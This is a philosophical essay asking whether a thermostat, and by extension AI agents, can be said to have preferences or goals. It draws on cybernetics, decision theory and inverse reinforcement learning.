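# Whether AI systems that act on the world are agents with preferences, from the thermostat to reinforcement learning

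## The claim that a thermostat has preferences

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word *agent* for a system that takes in information from its surroundings and selects actions that affect them. Robots, trading programs and chatbots that book flights are all agents in this sense, and the people who build them often say that they want or prefer things. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about what a preference is, mostly with humans in mind. An engineer who says that a program prefers one result to another might be describing any of three very different things: a pattern in what the program does, a component inside it, or a state of mind.

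A thermostat is about the simplest thing that anyone has seriously called an agent. David Poole and Alan Mackworth do so in their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023). In the section *Agents Situated in Environments*, they distinguish purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and act to try to reach the ones they prefer most, from non-purposive agents, which they group together as "nature". They count the thermostat as purposive. It senses the room and turns a heater on or off, and it has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it "arguably does not know these are its preferences". They add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. They argue that the whole point of designing an agent is to instil preferences in it, because an agent with none would by definition not care how the world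 turned out, so it would not matter to it what it did.

In the same passage, though, Poole and Mackworth say that whether an agent is purposive is "a modeling assumption". In their example, it may be appropriate to model a dog as purposive for some applications, such as drug-sniffing, but for others it is enough to treat it as part of the environment. This is in tension with their remark that preferences are embedded in the device, and it is easy to mistake a defence of one claim for a defence of the other. If preferences are embedded in the device, someone who takes it apart should find something there, whatever she wanted her model for. There may be nothing to find if purposiveness is the modeller's assumption, since the description then only has to be helpful.

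### One thermostat and some terms

Suppose a thermostat aims at 20 °C. It switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Poole and Mackworth describe a device of this kind in *Agent Design Space*, another section of the book, with two internal states (off and heating) and three states of the room (cold, comfortable and hot). With the numbers filled in, the rule looks like this:

| Internal state | Cold (19.5 °C or below) | Comfortable (in between) | Hot (20.5 °C or above) |
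|---|---|---|---|
| Off | switch heater on | leave it off | leave it off |
| Heating | leave it on | leave it on | switch heater off |

The device needs an internal state because of the middle column. At exactly 20 °C, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. The rule uses 19.5 and 20.5, not 20, which is the midpoint of the band and perhaps the number on the dial.

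The room is the thermostat's *environment*. A *state* is one way the world could be, and Poole and Mackworth include the condition of both the room and the device in it. Switching the heater on or off, or leaving it alone, is an *action*. The whole table is a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does.

A *preference* is a comparison in which an agent either prefers one outcome to another or is indifferent between them. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Poole and Mackworth prove that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet six conditions, including that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that its preferences never form a cycle. For the thermostat, one might assign 1 to every temperature inside the band and 0 to every temperature outside it.

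In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of its experience, and the system learns from these numbers. Textbooks usually place the source of the reward outside the learning agent. The thermostat has no reward function because it doesn't learn.

### The argument in steps

Poole and Mackworth do not set out a formal argument for the thermostat's preferences, but their book supplies most of the parts for one.

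1. The system has more than one action open to it.
2. Which action it takes depends on the state of the world that the action tends to produce. *(Disputed)*
3. To select actions by the states they produce is to rank those states. *(Disputed)*
4. A system that ranks states in this way has preferences. *(Disputed, and often left unstated)*
5. So the system has preferences.

Premise 1 requires only that the thermostat's hardware allows both settings and that conditions determine which one it is in, even if the thermostat could not have done otherwise on a given evening.

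Premise 2 is harder to defend than it looks. The table above lists the present temperature and the present condition of the heater, but not what the heater will do to the room. A critic can therefore argue that the thermostat responds only to a cause, and that the outcome mattered only to the designer, who knew that heaters warm rooms. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a similar case from nature in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. The dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away before the beetle gets back, it still makes the movements of plugging the nest. This behaviour evolved because plugged nests were good for beetles, but on this occasion the result makes no difference to what the beetle does. Premise 2 therefore holds for both the beetle and the thermostat if the dependence may run through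 evolution or a designer's choices, but it looks doubtful for both if the outcome has to play a part in how the system works now.

The best support for premise 3 in *Foundations of Computational Agents* is a remark about why an agent should be able to compare any two outcomes. Poole and Mackworth reason that an agent must act, and that if its actions lead to different outcomes, then by acting it is "explicitly or implicitly" preferring one of them. This is persuasive for an agent that chooses actions by their outcomes, as they assume agents do. Without that assumption, the argument proves too much, because it would imply that a river that ends up in one valley rather than another implicitly prefers that valley.

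Even a person who considers outcomes can choose between them without having ranked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She would choose one if forced to, but it would be strange to conclude that she had ranked them all along.

Most philosophers would dispute premise 4. The same encyclopedia entry treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they concern value and belong to the one who evaluates. A heater switch does not obviously evaluate anything. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. That would come close to making premise 4 true by definition, but economists have largely not followed him.

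The premise has some support in the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories tie desire to action, and in the simplest of them an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. If "organism" is widened to "system", a thermostat desires a warm room. But the theory also implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes belief, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about.

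The thermostat fits that version poorly. Its memory holds only whether the heater is on, and nothing about what warms a room. Poole and Mackworth call its two internal states "belief states", but this is a technical term for whatever an agent keeps in memory. The thermostat also isn't disposed to take *whatever* actions would help, since it will never shut a window.

Someone who rejects premise 4 but accepts the rest can still conclude that the thermostat has a *minimal preference*, meaning a ranking of states of the world that is reflected in the actions a system selects. Attributing a minimal preference to a system does not imply that it has a mind.

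### Three readings of the conclusion

"The thermostat has preferences" may mean only that it behaves *as if* it had them. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) adopt a similar standard for AI governance, calling an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They accept that there is no particular point at which a simple mechanism becomes an agent as it is gradually developed into an intelligent robot, and that the same robot may be an agent at work and a piece of metal at the scrapyard. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this reading the claim about the thermostat is easily true, but we learn little about the thermostat from it, because even a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl behaves as if it preferred to be low.

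A stronger reading is that some working part of the system plays the role of a preference. Guala (2017), in *Preferences*, offers a middle view of this kind, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on the agent's beliefs and can have different causes. In his example, Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. Tony refuses the next one out of a gut feeling, the one after that because he remembers the illness and thinks it over, and the third from habit. The mechanism changes each time, but Tony still prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza. The cause of a preference may be a voting rule in a hiring committee, and it is mechanical in a robot.

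One merit of this reading is that it can turn out false. The thermostat has a pair of switching points, and moving them changes the temperature at which the room settles, whereas the marble has no part that sets where it will come to rest. Guala requires more than a switching point, however. He counts mice and hermit crabs as having genuine preferences because their behaviour shifts systematically as experimenters vary the drawbacks and benefits of their options. Crabs given electric shocks, for instance, are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. A device that responds only to temperature cannot make such trade-offs.

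The strongest reading is that the thermostat has a mental state. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences, in people at least, are real psychological phenomena, as real as electrons, and not mere re-descriptions of behaviour. Almost nobody wants to say this of a thermostat. But this reading is closer than it seems to the one about working parts, because functionalists hold that a state is mental by virtue of the role it plays. For them, a part that fully played the role of a preference would be a mental state. Guala rejects this step from role to mental state, on the ground that no single science of the mental explains people, committees, crabs and robots alike.

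The word "intentional" also causes confusion. In everyday English, to do something intentionally is to do it on purpose. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean a mental state's capacity to be *about* something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two. A belief that it is raining is an intentional state in the philosophical sense, although nobody does anything by having it. Franz Brentano, who introduced the idea to modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have this aboutness and that nothing else does. Anyone who agrees with Brentano and calls the thermostat's setting an intentional state is therefore committed to the view that the thermostat has a mind.

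### "Agent" as a tool of analysis

Russell and Norvig take a more cautious view than Poole and Mackworth. They define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, but they say that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

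They also separate the standard of success from the machine. A designer picks a *performance measure*, which scores the sequence of environment states. *Intelligent Agents* describes a toy vacuum cleaner that works on two squares. It sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it earns one point per clean square at each time step, then, given a few assumptions about the dirt, no other agent has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every movement, the same unchanged machine scores poorly, because it keeps moving back and forth long after the floor is clean. This is a problem for premise 3, since a ranking in the designer's scoring rule need not also be in the machine.

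The calculator is also a problem for the argument, which, read loosely enough, gives it a preference for correct arithmetic. A calculator can display many different numbers, and one could write down a ranking with the correct sum at the top and say that it selects its display accordingly. The obvious difference is that the thermostat's action affects its next reading, because the heater warms the room. The calculator's display doesn't change which key someone presses next, at least not through the calculator's own workings.

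### The order of the tests

Anyone judging whether a system has preferences should first settle what the system is, where its boundary lies, and whether its actions affect what it later senses. Until then, the system has no definite actions or outcomes to rank. The evaluator can then look for a preference ordering in its behaviour and check whether the behaviour fits one ordering or many. An ordering provides a candidate goal, which the evaluator can compare with a plain mechanical account to see which explains more.

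She can do all of this by watching. To learn whether the outcome makes a difference to the action, as premise 2 requires, she has to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it then acts differently. That takes more access and work, so it makes sense to reserve it for systems that have passed the easier checks.

Whether preferences must be mental states can wait until a system has something that might be a mental state. This order of questions suits machines better than people. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds that a creature with feelings but no disposition to act could still have desires, and tests of behaviour would miss them. The last question is whose goal the system is pursuing. A thermostat's set point is its designer's or its owner's, and before calling a goal the system's own, we would want to know what learning and planning had contributed to it.

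## Deciding what the system is and whether feedback steers it

The word "thermostat" can mean the switch on the wall, the switch and the heater together, or, loosely, the whole heated house. These have different inputs and outputs, so a conclusion about one may not apply to the others.

The switch takes in the room's temperature and opens or closes an electrical contact. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the switch keeps working the same way while the room goes cold. If the system's boundary includes the heater, its output is heat, which changes the next reading. If the boundary includes the whole house, the room temperature becomes an internal condition, and the inputs from outside are weather and fuel. Nothing the house does changes the weather, so the system now fails the check that ruled out the calculator, which was whether its actions affect what it later senses, even though nothing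 physical has changed.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every verdict about agency depends on choices like this one. Under their definition, taken largely from the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires first committing to something else, and they call the whole set of commitments a *reference frame*.

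In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person exploring the world with a stick may treat the stick as part of herself or as another object, depending on what she is doing. The boundary of a learning program is ambiguous in the same way. One can draw it around a whole neural network, including the random number generator that feeds it, or around only the last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy counts as optimal.

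The second condition is meant to separate a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hit it. Whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables the causal model includes, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the same is true of their own causal test for agents. If a model of the thermostat contains only the weather and the heater's output, it will show the weather determining the output. Once the modeller adds the two switching points, part of what determines the output lies inside the device.

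The third condition needs a principle for telling serious goals from silly ones, since an observer can fit some goal to any behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. Dennett's intentional stance offers usefulness as one such principle.

Whether a system meets the fourth condition, adaptation, depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. The thermostat's output changes when the room cools, so in one sense it adapts. But the rule that links temperature to output never changes, so by a stricter standard the thermostat does not adapt.

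### Relative or arbitrary?

Depending on a frame of reference does not by itself make agency a matter of taste. Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 0 km/h relative to her seat and 100 km/h relative to the track, but her speed is a fact once someone has picked the frame. Speeds can also be converted from one frame to another by a rule, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame.

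We don't yet have a rule for converting judgments about agency from one reference frame to another. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have neither defined reference frames mathematically nor proved their main claim. But some facts are the same in every frame. For example, whether the room returns to 20 °C after someone shuts a window does not depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

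The comparison also fits some of the four choices better than others. Choosing a boundary is like choosing a frame, because it settles what the measurement is about. Choosing what counts as adaptation is more like choosing what a word means, since two engineers who agree on everything the thermostat does can still disagree about whether to call it adaptive.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They show that more than one choice is plausible, but a choice is arbitrary only if nothing favours one option over another, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame can be defended. The purpose of the question will often favour one option. For example, someone deciding whether to replace a faulty switch has a good reason to draw the boundary around the switch.

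So agency is relative to a frame, and the practical danger is changing that frame halfway through an argument. For the thermostat, we can put the boundary around the switch and heater and track two variables, the room temperature and whether the heater is on. We then count any change in output that depends on the temperature as adapting, and say the device has a goal if its output changes in ways that tend to bring it closer to some condition.

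### The 1943 classification

That last standard comes from wartime engineering. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that some machines have purposes and that one can tell which by studying their behaviour. The paper grew out of work by Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, on an unsuccessful device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that engineers already knew feedback from steam-engine governors and domestic thermostats, and that the new step was to apply the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

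Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignore how it works inside. They sort behaviour by four successive divisions.

The first distinction is between *active* and *passive* behaviour. An object behaves actively if it is the source of the energy in its output. A thrown ball is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy the bird controls is outside it. The wall switch on its own looks passive too, since it controls a current that it does not supply. A boiler with its own tank of oil is clearly active. An electric heater that draws on the mains as it runs is less clear, but we will assume that the thermostat counts as active.

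"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise as random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The paper acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the concept with the example of voluntary action. A person who drinks from a glass selects the goal of getting it to her mouth, not a sequence of muscle contractions.

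"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that its behavior is not directed at a goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands move regularly without heading towards a final condition. Someone can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. But homing is built into the operation of a target-seeking torpedo. All four machines have designers with purposes, so a designer's purpose cannot distinguish the torpedo from the clock.

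"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with *feedback* and behaviour without it. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's position and its goal controls the object's behaviour in a way that tends to close the gap. (In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, part of the output returns and adds to the input, so it corrects nothing.) The paper's example of purpose without feedback is a snake striking at a frog, since the strike is over before information about the frog's movements could alter it. The paper also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to conflict with the snake example. Presumably this means that the snake had to see the frog at some point before it struck.

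Feedback can make a light-seeking machine miss its target. If the machine overshoots, its correction may overshoot further in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more violently as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The thermostat also lets the temperature swing, between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, but these swings do not grow.

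The last division is between *predictive* and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows a source to its current position, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The thermostat is closer to the amoeba, since to count as predictive it would need to switch the heater on early when the room was cooling fast.

### Opening a window

In theory, then, the thermostat with its heater is active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive. Somebody has to disturb the system to check whether feedback governs it.

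Suppose it is 5 °C outside. A room whose heater runs without a break settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it:

resting temperature = outdoor temperature + (heater power ÷ heat lost per degree of difference)

Suppose the last term is 25 degrees with the window shut and 11 degrees with it open. An identical room next door has a heater that is stuck on.

| | Thermostat and heater | Heater stuck on |
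|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 30 °C |
| Window left open | 16 °C | 16 °C |
| Window shut again | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 30 °C |
| Window shut, 10 °C outside | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 35 °C |

While the window is open, the two rooms look the same. Both are at 16 °C with the heater running at full power, and the thermostat is failing to reach its goal. When someone shuts the window, both rooms warm up, but only the thermostat switches its heater off, at 20.5 °C. Warming the rooms from outside is an even quicker way to tell them apart. If strong sunshine takes them to 23 °C, the thermostat keeps its heater off while the jammed heater keeps running.

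A single disturbance can therefore mislead. Someone who saw only that the room next door fell to 16 °C and then climbed back to 30 °C might conclude that the jammed heater had a goal of 30 °C. The evaluator needs to vary the size and direction of the disturbance, and to watch the device's output as well as the temperature. The jammed heater's output is the same at 16 °C as at 30 °C, so it can't be responding to a gap between the room's temperature and a goal.

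A stone rolling downhill also fails. If someone kicks it back up the slope, it will roll down again but probably finish somewhere else, and a ledge will stop it for good. A marble in a bowl is harder to rule out because it returns to the same spot from any side. In a rounded bowl, the force pulling it back also increases, up to a point, with distance from the bottom, which looks a lot like an output controlled by an error. The room next door raises the same problem if we treat the room as the system, because a warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, and this brings it back to 30 °C.

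As Okasha (2022) relates in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel required that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and that it compensates for disturbances. He added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, like the marble's descent. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. One way to make sense of it is that a separate part of the thermostat links temperature to heating. An engineer could reverse that link, so that the heater came on when the room was hot, without changing the laws of cooling. Reversing the link between the marble's position and the force on it would require building a different bowl.

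### Return to a target

More recently, Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions to a much smaller set of target conditions, even when disturbed along the way. This definition includes the marble, but treats optimization as a matter of degree.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts correcting the damage, and the program still ends with the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result. A crew building a house from a blueprint has the same property, because if a visitor removes a wall overnight, the crew will put it back. Billiard balls do not have it. Moving one ball while they are all bouncing around changes where they come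 to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a nudge. (That verdict depends on taking the orbit as the target. If the target is a heap of wreckage on the ground, a low satellite will get there in the end, since the thin air slows it down.)

Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. For Flint, the difference is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand and how large they can be.

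Both heated rooms are optimizing systems by this definition, but the one with the thermostat is more robust. When the weather turns milder, in the last row of the table, the room with the jammed heater settles at a new temperature and the room with the thermostat does not. But when it is colder than about −5 °C outside, the thermostat's heater cannot bring the room to 20 °C, even with the window shut.

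Flint also asks whether a tiny change would give a system a different target that it would reach just as well, a property he calls *retargetability*. Turning the dial retargets the thermostat. People have long valued this feature. *The Engineering of Purpose*, on the history of feedback devices, opens with a 1624 description of the inventor Cornelis Drebbel's furnace, which could hold a fire at any desired heat. The room with the jammed heater has no such dial, so making it settle at 25 °C would require weakening the heater or removing some insulation. Of the properties in Flint's account, retargetability separates the thermostat most sharply from the jammed heater.

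Flint deliberately treats the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it acts on as one system, so his test applies to the heated room as a whole, not to the thermostat in particular. He holds that asking which part is "really" doing the optimizing often has no answer. A person needs a liver to earn money, but this does not make the liver a money-maker. To credit the switch and heater with keeping the room at 20 °C, we have to go back to the smaller boundary and look at what their output depends on.

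### The dispute of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 paper's definition of behaviour admits too much. It counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He was right, but the objection matters little. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already conceded that the word was too broad to be useful until behaviour was classified further, and their first division classes a still object as passive because it supplies no energy.

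A better example is a torpedo that a ship pulls by a rope tied to its nose. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a dissertation on the rise and fall of cybernetics, reports Taylor's claim that this torpedo too would count as having the ship for its goal, since it would eventually hit the ship and the rope would correct any drift on the way. As it stands, the example fails for the same reason as the still object, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo is passive. But if the torpedo had its own engine and the rope only pulled its nose back into line, it would be active, and its distance off course would control the correction. It would then seem to pass all the 1943 tests, and a defender of those tests would have to accept that a rope can be a guidance system.

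Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in October of the same year, this time without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints, they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver. According to Malapi-Nelson, they also dismissed some of Taylor's objections as merely verbal, and their strongest point was probably that he relied on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causation that does not suit complex systems.

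The car example is the better argument. The man has the same reason to jump out of the way in both cases, and anyone predicting where the car will go next needs to know the same thing about it. That is enough if "purposeful" labels a kind of behaviour, and a minimal preference requires nothing more. But it does not show that the machine has a purpose in the sense that the driver does, which was presumably what bothered Taylor. The argument about causation is weaker. The 1943 paper had stated that purposefulness, as it defined the term, was quite independent of causality, so a more modern theory of causes does little to defend the definition against the counterexample of a torpedo on a rope.

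Taylor's examples fail as he gave them, but he is right that the criteria admit too much. Seventy years of attempts to repair them have done little to change this. Okasha concludes that no definition based on observable behaviour has managed to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process and allow for goals that a system never reaches, all at once.

The other objection concerns goals that do not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that an object needs signals from a goal at some time in order to attain it. But Okasha gives the example of a salmon that swims for home when its native stream has dried up, and a stream that does not exist sends no signals. He thinks this problem is enough to defeat any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone, and he seems to be right.

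The phrase "signals from the goal" was a mistake even in the simplest cases, such as the thermostat. When the room is at 16 °C, there is no room at 20 °C to send a signal. The only signal comes from the cold room, and the device responds to it according to switching points that someone set beforehand. This suggests requiring a comparison between the present state and a standard inside the system instead. That standard can exist whether or not the goal does, so the requirement also works for the salmon.

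But it gives up the original programme of judging purpose from inputs and outputs without looking inside. Okasha recommends giving that up anyway. He argues that the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. In an old-fashioned thermostat, that state would be a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a contact at 20.5 °C. We can't find out whether the bent strip represents a temperature by opening more windows and observing how the heating responds.

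## Reading a preference ordering from behaviour

Someone who can't open the thermostat's case can still watch what it does and ask whether its actions fit a ranking of outcomes. Similarly, if a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price, economists infer that she prefers the apple, and they build a ranking from many such choices. A preference inferred from choices alone is called a *revealed preference*.

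The method requires some consistency. If the shopper takes the apple over the pear on Monday and the pear over the apple on Tuesday, no single strict ranking of the two fits both choices. She may be indifferent between them, or her tastes may have changed. She may also regard an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as different goods, in which case her choices were consistent. But an observer who can distinguish goods this way without restriction can explain away any choice.

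Samuelson hoped this approach would let him drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", though he may later have changed his mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many later economists have treated preferences as the ranking implicit in people's choices. Hausman (2012), who criticises this view, quotes the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, who say that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach. If they are synonyms, calling the thermostat a utility maximiser means only that it chooses.

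### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking shows which outcomes someone prefers, but not by how much. If someone ranks 20 °C above 16 °C and 16 °C above 10 °C, we do not know whether 16 °C is nearly as good as 20 °C or nearly as bad as 10 °C. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles supply this information. They called such a gamble a *lottery*, meaning a set of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as an even chance of a room at 20 °C or 16 °C. A certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

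Their theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists them in roughly this form:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
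- *Independence*: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when both come with the same Z the rest of the time.
- *Continuity*: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

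An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

To measure *u*, an experimenter could assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, say 20 °C, and 0 to the worst, say 10 °C. She then looks for the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between 16 °C for certain and a lottery that yields 20 °C with probability *p* and 10 °C otherwise. If *p* is 0.6, then *u*(16) = 0.6.

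She chose the 1 and the 0 arbitrarily. If she had started with 50 and 30, she would have arrived at 42 for 16 °C and predicted exactly the same choices. In general, she can replace *u* with *a·u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every lottery's expected utility changes by the same formula, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much utility an agent has in total, but differences in utility can still be compared. Here the step from 10 °C to 16 °C matters more to the agent than the step from 16 °C to 20 °C, by 0.6 to 0.4.

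### What the thermostat's switching supports

An obvious candidate for the thermostat's utility function is *u*(T) = −|T − 20|, which is 0 at 20 °C and falls by 1 for every degree in either direction. It fits most of what the device does. Heating at 16 °C and leaving the heater off at 23 °C both lead to temperatures with higher utility than the alternative.

The fit is not exact, though. Once the heater is on, the thermostat keeps it running until the room reaches 20.5 °C. A device that ranked temperatures by their distance from 20 °C, with no penalty for switching, would stop at 20 °C. We can fix the mismatch by adding a small penalty for each switch, which is sensible because frequent switching wears out a heater. Or we can flatten the function between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, so that every temperature in that band is equally good.

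A larger problem is how few comparisons the thermostat ever makes. From any given temperature, all it can do is make the room warmer or cooler than it would otherwise have been. Its behaviour in a cold room reveals that it ranks 19 °C above 18 °C, and its behaviour in a hot room that it ranks 21 °C above 22 °C. It never has to choose between 18 °C and 22 °C, and it never faces a gamble. Here are three utility functions that all fit its switching outside the band:

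| Utility falls with | 18 °C for certain | 22 °C for certain | Even chance of 20 °C and 16 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance from 20 °C | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| the square of the distance | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| distance, counted double on the cold side | −4 | −2 | −4 |

An agent with the top function would be indifferent between all three options. With the squared function it would avoid the gamble, and with the lopsided one it would choose the room at 22 °C. We cannot tell which function is right from anything the thermostat does. It also does not trade warmth against cost, since it switches at the same temperatures if the price of electricity doubles. We can recover only a ranking of cold temperatures and a ranking of hot ones, which meet in the middle.

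This gap may be in our evidence or in the thermostat itself. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no strict preference. Someone who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will choose either pot once a dollar is added to it. But she may have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and it violates Completeness.

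He also explains how an observer could detect such a gap in an agent whose tastes stay the same and which always takes an option it strictly prefers. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album but then accepts a swap for the album. This shows that it has no strict preference between them. If the observer then offers it the egg plus a dollar in return for the album, an indifferent agent would accept, so a refusal shows that the agent has a gap.

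Nobody can run this experiment on a thermostat, because it has no mechanism for swapping one outcome for another. An engineer could add one that selects between a room at 18 °C and a room at 22 °C, but she would first have to decide which it should select. The thermostat's existing rule does not rank the two, so even a better experiment would not find a hidden ranking.

### Some utility function fits any behaviour

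Even this thin ordering depended on the observer's initial decision to treat temperatures as the outcomes. Without such a decision, the claim that a system has preferences is compatible with any behaviour.

Researchers met one version of this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program receives an agent's policy, or examples of its behaviour, and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. One of these is always a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward no policy earns more than any other, so all policies are optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it. Zero reward therefore fits a thermostat and a heater that runs all summer equally well.

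Early programs ruled out a flat reward by searching for the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, since under a flat reward that margin is always zero. This requirement is sensible, but the researchers added it themselves and could not have learned it by watching the agent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may range over whole histories of the world. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the agent could have a utility function that rates the history we observed above every other. For the thermostat, we might award one point each time it does what its table of responses prescribes and none otherwise, which gives it a perfect score. A robot that only twitches also gets a perfect score if we award a point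 for each twitch.

Shah concluded that a system is not necessarily goal-directed just because it maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that this argument is technically sound but overlooks an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Such a connection may well exist in systems that people have reason to build, but it would have to rest on more than the existence of a utility function, because the twitching robot has one too.

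The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains an agent that already has preferences over lotteries. An observer, however, sees only one history and never sees the agent choose between two histories. If every outcome is an entire history, no outcome comes up twice and Monday's apple is never the same thing as Tuesday's, so no choice can conflict with any other.

### Three readings of one thermostat

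Even if we take the outcomes to be temperatures, we still have to assume something about how well the system pursues its preferences. An observer who took every move as a sign of preference would wrongly conclude that a chess player who blundered away her queen wanted to lose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the inference of preferences from behaviour by splitting an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π and has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π. But every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless.

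For the thermostat, three pairs matter most:

| Reading | What the thermostat wants | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | a room close to 20 °C | it does what brings about what it wants |
| Perverse | a room far from 20 °C | it does what prevents what it wants |
| Fixed rule | nothing | it follows its table, whatever the reward |

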